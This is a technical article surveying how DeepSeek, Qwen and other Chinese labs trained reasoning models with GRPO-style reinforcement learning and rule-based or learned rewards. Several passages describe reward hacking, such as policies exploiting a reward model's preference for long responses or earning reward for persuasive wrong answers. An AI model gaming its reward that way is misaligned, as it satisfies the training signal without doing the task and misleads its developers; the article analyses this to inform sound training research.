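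Other researchers have adopted DeepSeek's reasoning along with its method. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), on teaching models calculus, follows DeepSeek-R1 in using rule-based rewards and lists reward hacking and pipeline complexity as the two problems with neural reward models. The researchers also wanted a simple reward because they were studying the order of the training problems. They tried adding bonuses for identifying the right rule of calculus, for using the solutions to simpler problems, and for individual steps, which together raised the result by only 1.0 point. That suggests an outcome reward captures most of the benefit on such problems, but it doesn't test whether neural reward models get hacked. If most papers that repeat DeepSeek's claim about hacking cite DeepSeek as their source, the claim can look better supported than it is.

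*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives more weight to the tasks. It argues that process reward models are unnecessary in mathematics and code because a correct final answer provides enough signal, even after a long chain of reasoning. It also argues that rewarding each step could prevent a policy from learning to correct itself, since every step would have to look right the first time. On this view, DeepSeek could do without a learned reward model because it had chosen problems with known answers.

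Checkable answers explain well why DeepSeek used rules for mathematics and kept reward models for writing, but not when it switched to rules. In the first half of 2024, DeepSeek already had known answers and test cases, but used them to train reward models. By R1-Zero, it was training for thousands of steps on responses that could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Longer training gives a policy more opportunity to exploit a learned scorer, and also requires more resources to run the scorer and keep it current. This change is consistent with DeepSeek's account, but also with a decision made only to save resources.

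## How did Qwen make the move?

Qwen changed its algorithm before it changed its rewards. The team began using GRPO in 2024, first for its mathematics models and then for its general ones. A learned reward model still scored the responses, alone or together with a rule. In March 2025, the team announced QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose rewards in mathematics and coding came from checking answers and running code. In July 2025, it published a replacement for GRPO.

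| Date of report | Model | Algorithm | What scored the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Qwen | PPO | Reward model |
| July 2024 | Qwen2 | DPO | People and rules at first, then a reward model |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math | GRPO | Answer checker and reward model combined |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5 | DPO, then GRPO | Mainly rules for DPO, a reward model for GRPO |
| March 2025 | QwQ-32B (first stage) | Not named | Answer checker and code execution |
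| May 2025 | Qwen3 (reasoning stage) | GRPO | Verifiers, largely rules |

### From PPO to DPO

The procedure in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) closely follows InstructGPT's. Annotators scored responses from Qwen models of several sizes, and the team turned the scores into pairs and trained a reward model on them. The team sorted the prompts with about 6,600 tags to keep them varied. It trained the value model alone for 50 steps so that it could adapt to the reward model, then ran PPO with the usual four models. The policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath.

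On 300 Chinese instructions, annotators ranked the 14-billion-parameter model higher after this training than after SFT alone. But the reward model often disagreed with people. On pairs written by Qwen models before reinforcement learning, it picked the response people preferred 74.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On a set that included responses from models after reinforcement learning, the figure was 69.7 per cent. The reward model may have been less reliable on text from a policy trained against it, or the second set may have been harder because its responses were closer in quality.

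The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with DPO instead of PPO, in two stages. The first stage used pairs of responses prepared in advance. People ranked some of the responses, but programs did much of the sorting for checkable tasks. In mathematics, the team paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. For code, language models wrote both solutions and test cases, and the team ran the solutions against the tests. For instructions with a constraint, such as a length limit, a language model wrote a short Python function to check whether a response obeyed it.

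In the second stage, the policy wrote several new responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. DPO then trained the policy on that pair by reducing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, but it replaces the scores with the policy's own probabilities relative to the reference model's. It uses only the order of the two responses, so a pair that the reward model scored 6 and 1 has the same effect as a pair it scored 3.1 and 3.0. The responses in between have no effect. GRPO also loses the size of the gap when there are only two responses, because dividing by the standard deviation always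 gives advantages of +1 and −1. With larger groups, it uses every response and keeps the relative spacing of their rewards.

### Qwen2.5-Math's mixed reward

Qwen first used GRPO for Qwen2-Math, a specialised model it released in August 2024. The team says a learned reward model played a key role. The model's successor followed a month later, and *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its reward, which combines a reward model with an answer checker.

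The Qwen team trained the reward model on 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six responses to each. A program compared each response's final answer with the known answer and labelled the response correct or incorrect. If $k$ of the six were correct, the loss averaged over all $k(6-k)$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, so two correct responses gave eight pairs. The team dropped problems where all six were correct or all six were incorrect, because these gave no pairs.

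Yang and colleagues wanted the reward model to give more detailed feedback than the final answer does, including on the quality of the reasoning. But the labels record only whether the final answer was right, and the loss never compares two correct responses. One correct solution therefore scores higher than another because it looks more like the correct solutions in the training data. That resemblance may reflect sounder reasoning or just a style that tends to accompany right answers.

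For reinforcement learning, the team combined the two scores as follows:

$$r = \sigma(\alpha\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

The reward model's score $r_m$ can be any number, and the checker's result $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the first term between 0 and 1, and the second term is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Correct answers therefore score between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0.

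Suppose the reward model dislikes a correct answer and gives it −2. Its reward is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. A wrong answer that the reward model likes and scores +4 gets $\sigma(2) - 1 = -0.12$. The correct answer still comes out ahead, as it would however far apart the two scores were. Here are both answers in a group of four, with the advantages that GRPO would give them under the mixed reward and under the checker alone:

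| Final answer | Reward model's score | Mixed reward | Advantage, mixed reward | Advantage, checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +4 | 0.88 | +1.32 | +1.00 |
| Correct | −2 | 0.27 | +0.36 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | +4 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | −4 | −0.88 | −1.44 | −1.00 |

The mixed reward gives more reinforcement to the better-looking of two correct answers and a smaller penalty to the more plausible of two wrong ones. It also removes the most damaging kind of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one.

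But GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, not with zero, so giving correct answers higher rewards than wrong ones doesn't ensure that training encourages only the correct ones. Suppose that in another group the correct answer with a score of −2 appears beside two correct answers and a wrong one, all scored +4. The average reward is 0.48, so the answer scored −2 has an advantage of −0.49, and training makes it less likely. In a group with that same correct answer, two wrong answers scored −4 and a wrong answer scored +4, the last has an advantage of +0.57, so training makes it more likely. When a policy can't solve a problem, it can still earn a positive advantage by writing a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

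The choice of questions reduced this danger. The team had SFT models of different sizes answer each question eight times and kept only the questions with two to five correct answers, which left 66,000. The team reasoned that the policy couldn't yet learn from the harder questions and didn't need the easier ones. This filtering should also have made groups with no correct answer rare, at least for a policy about as able as those models. The team sampled 32 responses per question, and if a policy has a 25 per cent chance of answering correctly, all 32 will be wrong in only about one in 10,000 groups.

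Yang and colleagues also used the reward model after training to choose among eight responses to a test question. The table gives average accuracy on seven English benchmarks for a single response, the most common of eight answers, and the response chosen with the reward model.

| Model | Single response | Most common of eight | Reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
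| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

In Math-Shepherd, choosing answers to MATH problems with the reward model became less accurate after reinforcement learning than taking the most common answer. Choosing with Qwen's reward model remained more accurate on MATH, by 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The checker may have given the policy fewer opportunities to exploit the reward model, but Qwen's reward model also had far more training data. Its average lead was small for the 72-billion-parameter model, and on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-STEM its choice was right 80.1 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for the most common answer.

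The team doesn't compare the mixed reward with the checker alone, so it is unclear whether the mixed reward worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 75.1 per cent for Qwen2-Math to 83.6 per cent, but Qwen had also changed the base model, the pretraining data and the SFT data, so improvements over Qwen2-Math don't isolate the effect of the reward.

### GRPO with a learned reward in Qwen2.5

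The general Qwen2.5 models used GRPO with a learned reward model. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), reinforcement learning again had two stages, DPO and GRPO, and only the DPO stage used rules.

For DPO, the team collected about 150,000 pairs in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. The SFT model answered new questions, and each pair combined a preferred response that passed checks such as answer matching and code execution with a rejected response that failed them. People and automated systems then reviewed the data. The team says these tasks have standard answers but are difficult for a reward model to judge. Its concern was the reward model's accuracy, whereas DeepSeek's was reward hacking.

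The Qwen team then ran GRPO with a reward model trained to judge truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. Both people and automated systems labelled the reward model's training pairs. The responses came from Qwen models at several stages of training, including some that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they should better resemble the text the policy would later produce. The team also trained the reward model on the DPO pairs, so the rules indirectly influenced the GRPO stage.

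The policy generated eight responses to each question, and the team prioritized the questions whose responses varied most in score. This is a sensible use of computation, because GRPO learns little from uniform scores. But scores can also vary because the reward model is inconsistent, and the method doesn't distinguish this from real differences in response quality.

The learned reward also limited which tasks the team could train on. The team used only short instructions in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Turbo, which can process up to a million tokens, because training on long inputs was expensive and it found few reward models that could give useful scores for such tasks. It reports that this training still made responses to long inputs match human preferences better.

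### QwQ-32B

Qwen released QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025, less than two months after DeepSeek-R1. Qwen started from a "cold-start checkpoint" and ran the first stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only. Rather than relying on "traditional reward models", the team used a verifier to check the final answers to mathematics problems and a server to run the policy's programs against test cases. According to *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the policy got no partial credit for intermediate steps.

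In these subjects, Qwen had thus dropped the reward model that Qwen2.5-Math used to rank answers. The announcement says Qwen used the verifier to ensure that final solutions were correct. It also reports that performance in both subjects kept improving as training went on, but its description of this stage doesn't name an algorithm. *Compact Reasoning* lists the training data as undisclosed.

In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Qwen claims that QwQ-32B performs comparably to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. QwQ-32B needs far less memory, but the computation per token is similar because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

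Qwen took GRPO from DeepSeek's work and credits *DeepSeekMath* for it. The timing of QwQ-32B suggests that R1 also had some influence on Qwen's rewards. But Qwen was already using checks of its own. It had sorted its DPO pairs with checks on mathematics and code, and later, four months before R1 appeared, it used an answer checker for part of Qwen2.5-Math's reward. By 2025 it only had to remove the reward model from a system that already had a checker.

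### Qwen3's reasoning stage

Qwen3 can answer directly or reason at length first. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models: SFT on examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more SFT to add the ability to answer directly, and reinforcement learning on general tasks.

The reasoning stage used only 3,995 questions, each paired with a verifier. DeepSeek lists about 20 times as many reasoning prompts for R1 (80,000). Qwen chose questions that it hadn't used in the preceding SFT, that the model could learn from, that were as hard as possible, and that covered a broad range of subjects. It trained the model using GRPO, with large batches and many responses to each question. It also reused responses for several updates, so the model often learned from responses generated by a slightly older version of itself.

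Qwen kept the policy's entropy stable or slowly rising during training. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it falls too far, the policy writes nearly the same response every time, and GRPO has nothing to compare. Over 170 training steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, or from about 21 correct answers to between 25 and 26.

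R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, but it began at 15.6 per cent, and the two models' steps differed in size, so the counts aren't comparable. Qwen3 began the reasoning stage at 70.1 per cent because it had already learned from long solutions. QwQ-32B wrote candidate solutions for the first SFT stage, and Qwen removed those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork. Qwen3 therefore probably learned by imitation some of what QwQ-32B had learned from rule-based rewards. The 15-point gain measures only what the reasoning stage added, not the total effect of rule-based rewards.

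The report explains why rules help in the section on general tasks, where the team combined them with two kinds of model-based scoring. It says that well-designed rules can judge correctness "with high precision, preventing issues like reward hacking". This claim goes further than the section's evidence, which includes no comparison between rules and a reward model. It also depends heavily on the rules being well designed. Even a precise rule may reject correct answers with unusual wording, and Qwen gives this as a reason for sometimes using a language model to score responses against a reference answer instead.

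Most of the Qwen3 models didn't go through this reasoning stage. Qwen instead used distillation for five smaller models and the mid-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each first trained on responses from a larger teacher model, then went through on-policy distillation. Qwen found that this gave much better results than reinforcement learning and was more efficient. Rule-based rewards therefore shaped these models mostly through their teachers.

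### GSPO replaces GRPO's token ratios

In July 2025 Qwen introduced a successor to GRPO in the paper *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO). Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO was severely unstable when they trained very large models, and that a run could collapse beyond repair. Going back to an earlier version of the model, changing the clipping limits or switching to other questions didn't help. The paper doesn't specify where GSPO's reward comes from, and assumes only that a verifier gives each response a score between 0 and 1.

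Zheng and colleagues identified a problem with GRPO's probability ratios, which are meant to correct for the fact that an older policy wrote the text. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the old policy continued with "so" 20 per cent of the time and "but" 80 per cent of the time, while the current policy would choose them 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the results for "so" by 2 and those for "but" by 0.75 corrects for the difference, and over many samples the estimate is right on average. But a response contains only one token at each position, so GRPO applies a weight of either 2 or 0.75. The researchers argue that this adds noise at every token, that the noise builds up over long responses, and that clipping makes it worse.

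GSPO keeps GRPO's group advantage, including the division by the standard deviation, but uses a single ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated response $y_i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. The ratio is the geometric mean of GRPO's token ratios. If half the tokens in a response have become 1.25 times as likely and the other half 0.8 times as likely, GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. In GSPO these changes cancel out, so every token has a weight of 1.

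Without the exponent, small changes would multiply. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that each become 0.1 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole response was about 2.7, while GSPO's would be 1.001. GSPO's clipping limits therefore have to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues let $s_i$ fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. At 1.001, a good response in this example would be past the upper limit and would contribute nothing more to the update.

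GSPO therefore clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and it excluded about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did. The team was surprised that training was still more efficient than with GRPO, and took this as a sign that GRPO's updates were very noisy.

### Why mixtures of experts made the problem worse

The instability was worst in mixture-of-experts models, because updates change which experts process a token. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 per cent of the experts activated for the same response were different. This can change a token's probability sharply, so its probability ratio no longer measures a gradual change in the policy. The probability of the whole response changes much less.

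Qwen had previously dealt with this by "Routing Replay", which makes the current policy reuse the old policy's experts, much as DeepSeek does. Without it, GRPO didn't converge properly on these models. But the method takes extra memory and communication between processors, and it may prevent the model from using its full capacity. DeepSeek kept GRPO and its own version of replay, while Qwen replaced GRPO with GSPO, which it reports trains stably without any replay.

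A single ratio should also tolerate differences between the probabilities computed by the generation and training software. Developers usually avoid this mismatch by recomputing the old policy's probabilities with the training software. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could skip this step and use the generation software's probabilities directly, but they report no measurements of this.

### The evidence for GSPO

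Qwen compared GRPO and GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after a short SFT stage. GRPO used carefully tuned clipping limits and Routing Replay, while GSPO ran without replay. With the same compute and number of questions, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and did better on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no table of final scores. Zheng and colleagues also say that they used GSPO for the latest Qwen3 models and that it contributed to the models' improvement.

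This is good evidence that GSPO suited Qwen's own models, but weaker evidence for the explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests two variants of GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mathematics problems. Both clip whole responses, but only one multiplies the update by the ratio $s_i$. Their learning curves mostly overlap, though the paper describes the test as preliminary. It hypothesizes that GSPO works because clipping whole responses keeps the policy from changing too fast, and that the correction for outdated text is probably unnecessary.

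Qwen's clipping limits help explain the result, because multiplying by a ratio within a few ten-thousandths of 1 hardly changes anything. The exponent also makes $s_i$ differ from the exact correction in importance sampling theory, which is the full ratio (2.7 in the earlier example). Qwen accepted this difference to keep the numbers stable.

Later papers object that GSPO is too coarse. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that giving every token the same ratio obscures which tokens contributed to the result, and that GSPO's narrow clipping limits can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) accepts that GSPO makes training more stable but objects that it treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. Zheng and colleagues had anticipated part of this with GSPO-token, a variant that allows a different advantage for each token and is meant for tasks such as multi-turn conversations. However,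 GRPO's separate ratios don't identify the useful steps either, because they measure only how much the policy has changed since it generated each token.

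## Did other Chinese labs make the same two changes?

Other Chinese labs mostly trained without a value model in 2025, though ByteDance reported better results with one. The labs disagreed about the rest of GRPO. They all rewarded correctness on tasks with known answers, though Moonshot and Zhipu used trained models for some of the checking. The labs that also trained on open-ended requests kept learned rewards for those requests.

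### Moonshot's case against the value model

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, published its reasoning model within days of DeepSeek-R1, so neither lab is likely to have copied the other. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives its algorithm from mirror descent, a general optimisation method, but the result resembles GRPO. The policy generates several responses to a question, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The algorithm does not divide this difference by the standard deviation, a step DeepSeek also dropped later that year for V3.2.

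DeepSeek had argued that a value model takes a lot of compute and predicts the outcome of long reasoning poorly. Du and colleagues at Moonshot objected that even a perfect value model could discourage mistakes from which the policy can recover. Suppose a partial solution has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the policy then writes a faulty step that lowers it to 40 per cent. A perfect value model's estimate falls by 0.2, so PPO can make that step less likely even if the policy later notices the mistake and reaches the right answer. Moonshot wanted the policy to learn from such recoveries. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer reinforces the whole sequence, including the error and its correction.

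That update also reinforces the error, which a better solution would avoid. The objection also depends on how PPO uses the value model. When λ is 1, the faulty step's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's earlier prediction, or 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so PPO would reinforce the recovery too.

### ByteDance's repairs to GRPO

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that the published GRPO recipe did not reproduce DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model and scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024. *DAPO* (2025) reports that plain GRPO on the same model reached only 30 per cent. The team then made five changes, one after another.

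| Change added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30% |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38% |
| Penalise responses gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Weight every token equally | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The clipping change addresses a loss of variety in the responses. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100. Common tokens therefore become near-certain and rare ones stay rare, so the responses in a group end up almost identical. Raising the limit to 0.28 lets the rare token reach 1.28 per cent in one round.

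The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Previously, the team had given every truncated response a low reward, even when its reasoning was sound.

The largest gain came from the last change, which was to keep sampling questions until every group in the batch had both right and wrong answers. DAPO reached its final score in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but the step count doesn't include the responses DAPO generated and threw away. The team argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because most of the generation time is spent waiting for the longest responses.

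Each row of the table builds on the one above, so the table doesn't show what any change would achieve alone. But two runs that both use a group average differ by 20 points, so a comparison between GRPO and another algorithm can depend heavily on which version of GRPO the researchers ran.

### VAPO put the value model back

A month after DAPO, ByteDance published the strongest evidence that models can be trained for long reasoning without dropping the value model. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with a modified PPO and scored 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024, or about 18 of the 30 problems, compared with DAPO's 15. Three runs all peaked at 60 or 61 per cent. Like the DAPO team, they used no SFT.

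Yue and colleagues' standard PPO run had collapsed, reaching only 5 per cent as the policy stopped reasoning and answered directly. They blamed the value model, which had started from the weights of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. They therefore trained the value model alone for 50 steps before updating the policy. Qwen had done the same in 2023.

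They also changed PPO's λ setting. The value model itself learned with λ at 1, so that its target was the final reward and not its own later guesses. For the policy, λ depended on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. In the longer response, the final reward still has 37 per cent of its weight 500 tokens before the end, whereas with the usual λ of 0.95 it has practically none. For tokens earlier than that, the policy learns mainly from changes in the value model's predictions, the step-by-step credit that Moonshot distrusted. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO had come close to GRPO only when λ was 1.

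To test the parts, the team removed one modification at a time from the complete method.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without training the value model first | 11% |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the value model | 33% |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45% |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46% |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53% |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
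| VAPO without several responses per question | 55% |
| Complete VAPO | 60% |

VAPO does worse than DAPO if any of the three repairs to the value model is missing, which supports DeepSeek's remark that PPO needs more tuning. But with all three in place, the value model seems to be worth having. The strongest evidence is the version without several responses per question, which has no group to average and still scores five points more than DAPO.

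The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value model, however. VAPO adds a loss that makes the policy imitate its own correct answers, and it doesn't replace uninformative questions as DAPO does. Yue and colleagues don't report a run that replaces only the value model with a group average, and they took DAPO's score from its own publication. VAPO matched that score in 60 per cent as many steps as DAPO, but each VAPO step also has to run and update a value model.

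Other evidence is less favourable to value models. Yue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, another 2025 project, used PPO with a value model and only matched methods without one. It used the whole final reward as its signal, much as PPO does when λ is 1. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical reply, accepts VAPO's results but questions how faithfully a value model can represent long symbolic reasoning and how well VAPO would generalise.

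Both ByteDance experiments also scored far below the company's best reasoning model, for which *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports 86.7 per cent on AIME 2024. VAPO shows that a value model can work for long reasoning at 32 billion parameters. But DeepSeek was concerned about the compute and memory a value model needs, which grow with the size of the policy, and an experiment at this size can't settle that concern.

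### MiniMax and Zhipu changed other parts of GRPO

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, kept the group average but objected to GRPO's clipping. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes early experiments in which GRPO failed to develop long reasoning. The team traced this to the clipping of words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction. The base model rarely used these words, so their probabilities rose quickly in relative terms and soon passed the clipping limit. MiniMax made 16 updates from each batch of responses, and these words contributed nothing after the first update.

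Its replacement, CISPO, limits a token's weight without discarding the token. Each token contributes

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\big)\,\hat{A}_i\,\log \pi_\theta$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is GRPO's probability ratio, $\hat{A}_i$ is its group advantage, and sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. Suppose "Wait" in a correct response has risen from 1 to 2 per cent, so that its ratio is 2. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO ignores the token for the rest of the round. CISPO continues to reinforce it with a weight of 1.2.

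MiniMax tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's mathematics questions. CISPO beat GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO in half the steps. Qwen's GSPO also beat GRPO, but GSPO excludes far more tokens than GRPO does, while CISPO excludes none. The labs' explanations of what is wrong with GRPO's clipping are hard to reconcile, although they used different models and different numbers of updates per batch, which may explain some of the conflict.

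DAPO introduced equal token weights to control length, but they caused problems at MiniMax. As the team raised the limit on responses from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, wrong responses lengthened faster than correct ones. Very large negative updates accumulated near the end of the wrong responses, and the policy began to end its responses in garbled text. MiniMax went back to weighting partly by response and stopped generation once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 99 per cent, a sign that the policy was repeating itself.

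Zhipu, a Beijing company, stayed closer to DeepSeek's algorithm. For reasoning tasks, *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes GRPO without the KL penalty. For agents that search the web or write software, it uses the reward minus the group average, as Moonshot did. To deal with uninformative groups, Zhipu changed the questions during training, starting with moderately difficult problems and then switching to ones the model had failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. In an experiment on a smaller model, AIME accuracy kept rising after the switch but levelled off in a run that kept using moderate problems.

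*GLM-5* (February 2026) still bases its reasoning training on GRPO, with 32 responses per question and no KL penalty. Its formula divides by both the standard deviation and the response length, although Zhipu had found while developing GLM-4.5 that training on code went faster when all tokens had equal weight. The main addition is IcePop, which deals with the generation and training software giving the same token different probabilities, a mismatch DeepSeek also had to correct for V3.2. IcePop discards any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, such as one given 10 per cent by the generation software and 4 per cent by the training software.

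MiniMax had the same mismatch and reduced it by computing the output layer at higher numerical precision. As these labs scaled up GRPO-style training, they had to work on problems unrelated to the choice between a value model and a group average.

### Programs and models as answer checkers

DAPO uses the simplest correctness reward of any lab, giving +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 if it isn't. Like DeepSeek, the team cites reward hacking as its reason for not using a reward model, but it reports no test of one. GRPO rescales the rewards, so +1 and −1 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0 if there were no length penalty. The wider gap matters because it limits even the full penalty to half the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

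Programs often misread formulas, so to make the rule accurate, the team had a language model rewrite each problem to have a whole number as its answer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the rewritten problem would ask for $a+b+c$. This produced 17,000 questions that a program can mark almost without error. However, different original answers can give the same whole number. If the correct answer is $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$, a policy that arrives at $(2+\sqrt{5})/3$ will also write 10 and receive the full reward.

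MiniMax also selected questions to suit its checker. It removed proofs and true-or-false questions and kept only problems whose reference answers the checker could read. It rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones to make guessing harder, whereas DeepSeek kept its science questions multiple-choice. The final set had nearly 50,000 mathematics problems and 53,000 logic puzzles, both marked by programs. It also had 30,000 programming problems with test cases and several thousand tasks from real software projects.

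Moonshot used test cases to check code and a trained reward model to mark mathematics. The model compares each response with a reference answer, so it scores responses for correctness rather than general quality. Du and colleagues built two versions, one that gives a score immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first. In manual spot checks, the first was right 84.4 per cent of the time and the second 98.5 per cent, and Moonshot used the second for training.

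The accuracy gap matters most on hard questions. Suppose the policy gets 100 of 1,000 answers right, and each reward model is as likely to misjudge a right answer as a wrong one. The immediate version would accept 84 correct answers and 140 wrong ones, so most of the rewards would go to mistakes. The reasoning version would accept about 98 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. The spot checks show that learned reward models can differ widely in accuracy, but not how either version would hold up in long training.

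By 2026 Zhipu was also using models to judge some answers. For mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, *GLM-5* assigns each source of questions its own judge model or evaluation system, which gives a binary reward. This reward is as simple as one from a rule, though a neural network may have determined it.

### Learned rewards for open-ended requests

MiniMax used a generative reward model to score 25,000 training samples that its rules couldn't. Some had a correct answer that could be worded in many ways, so the reward model graded how well the policy's response matched it on a five-point scale. Others, such as creative writing tasks, had no correct answer. For these, MiniMax collected responses from several models and chose one as a reference. The reward model then judged whether the policy's response was worse (−1), about as good (0) or better (+1). If the request included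 a constraint that a rule could check, MiniMax checked it separately.

The reward model gave long responses higher scores even when shorter ones were better. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax tried to correct this by varying the length of its examples, adding adversarial ones and changing the model's design, but the bias often reappeared during training. The team then monitored the training run and recalibrated the reward model immediately if responses grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. It also limited extreme rewards and introduced the open-ended tasks gradually, after a period of training with rule-based rewards alone.

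MiniMax gives no figures for how often it had to intervene. But it identifies the flaw that the policy exploited, so its account of reward hacking is more specific than DeepSeek's graph of helpfulness scores and Codeforces accuracy.

Zhipu had better results, at least over a shorter run. For instructions with several constraints, *GLM-4.5* combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Over about 1,000 steps of GRPO, scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose with the reward, and Zhipu saw no clear evidence of reward hacking. The rules may explain much of this, since many of these constraints are checkable. For general requests, Zhipu used about 5,000 prompts and combined a reward model trained on human preferences with AI scores based on written criteria.

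GLM-5 keeps this mixture. Its general stage aims for correctness, natural and empathetic conversation, and quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play. It combines scores from rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Moonshot also added a rubric-based reward for such tasks in *Kimi K2*.

### How far the two changes spread

Comparing responses to the same question became the usual way to train, and even VAPO samples several responses per question. Many labs, but not all, dropped the value model, and they agreed even less on GRPO's exact formula. GLM-5 shows that Zhipu still built on GRPO in early 2026, as DeepSeek did for the V4 preview, but GLM-5 doesn't show whether Moonshot, Xiaomi, Tencent or ByteDance did.

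Every method in the table rewards correctness on checkable tasks, including the one with a value model, so this practice spread further than either of the two changes. Relying entirely on a fixed program to check answers did not become general practice, and neither did using rule-based rewards for other requests. A dash in the last column means that the work describes reinforcement learning only on questions with known answers.

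| Lab | Model or method | Date | Algorithm | Reward for checkable tasks | Reward for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Mirror descent with a group average | Test cases for code, a reasoning reward model for mathematics | — |
| ByteDance | DAPO | March 2025 | Modified GRPO | Answer matcher | — |
| ByteDance | VAPO | April 2025 | Modified PPO with a value model | Verifier | — |
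| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | CISPO with GRPO's advantage | Rules, or a generative reward model where wording varies | Generative reward model, with rules for constraints |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | GRPO without a KL penalty | Mainly answer checks and test cases | Rules, a preference reward model and AI scoring |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | February 2026 | GRPO with IcePop, without a KL penalty | Judge models or evaluation systems | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models |

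## How do rule-based rewards go wrong?

A rule can reject a correct answer or reward a wrong one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both kinds of error and suggest that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Random rewards also improved some Qwen models nearly as much as correct rewards did, so a higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rule.

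### Correct answers that the rule rejects

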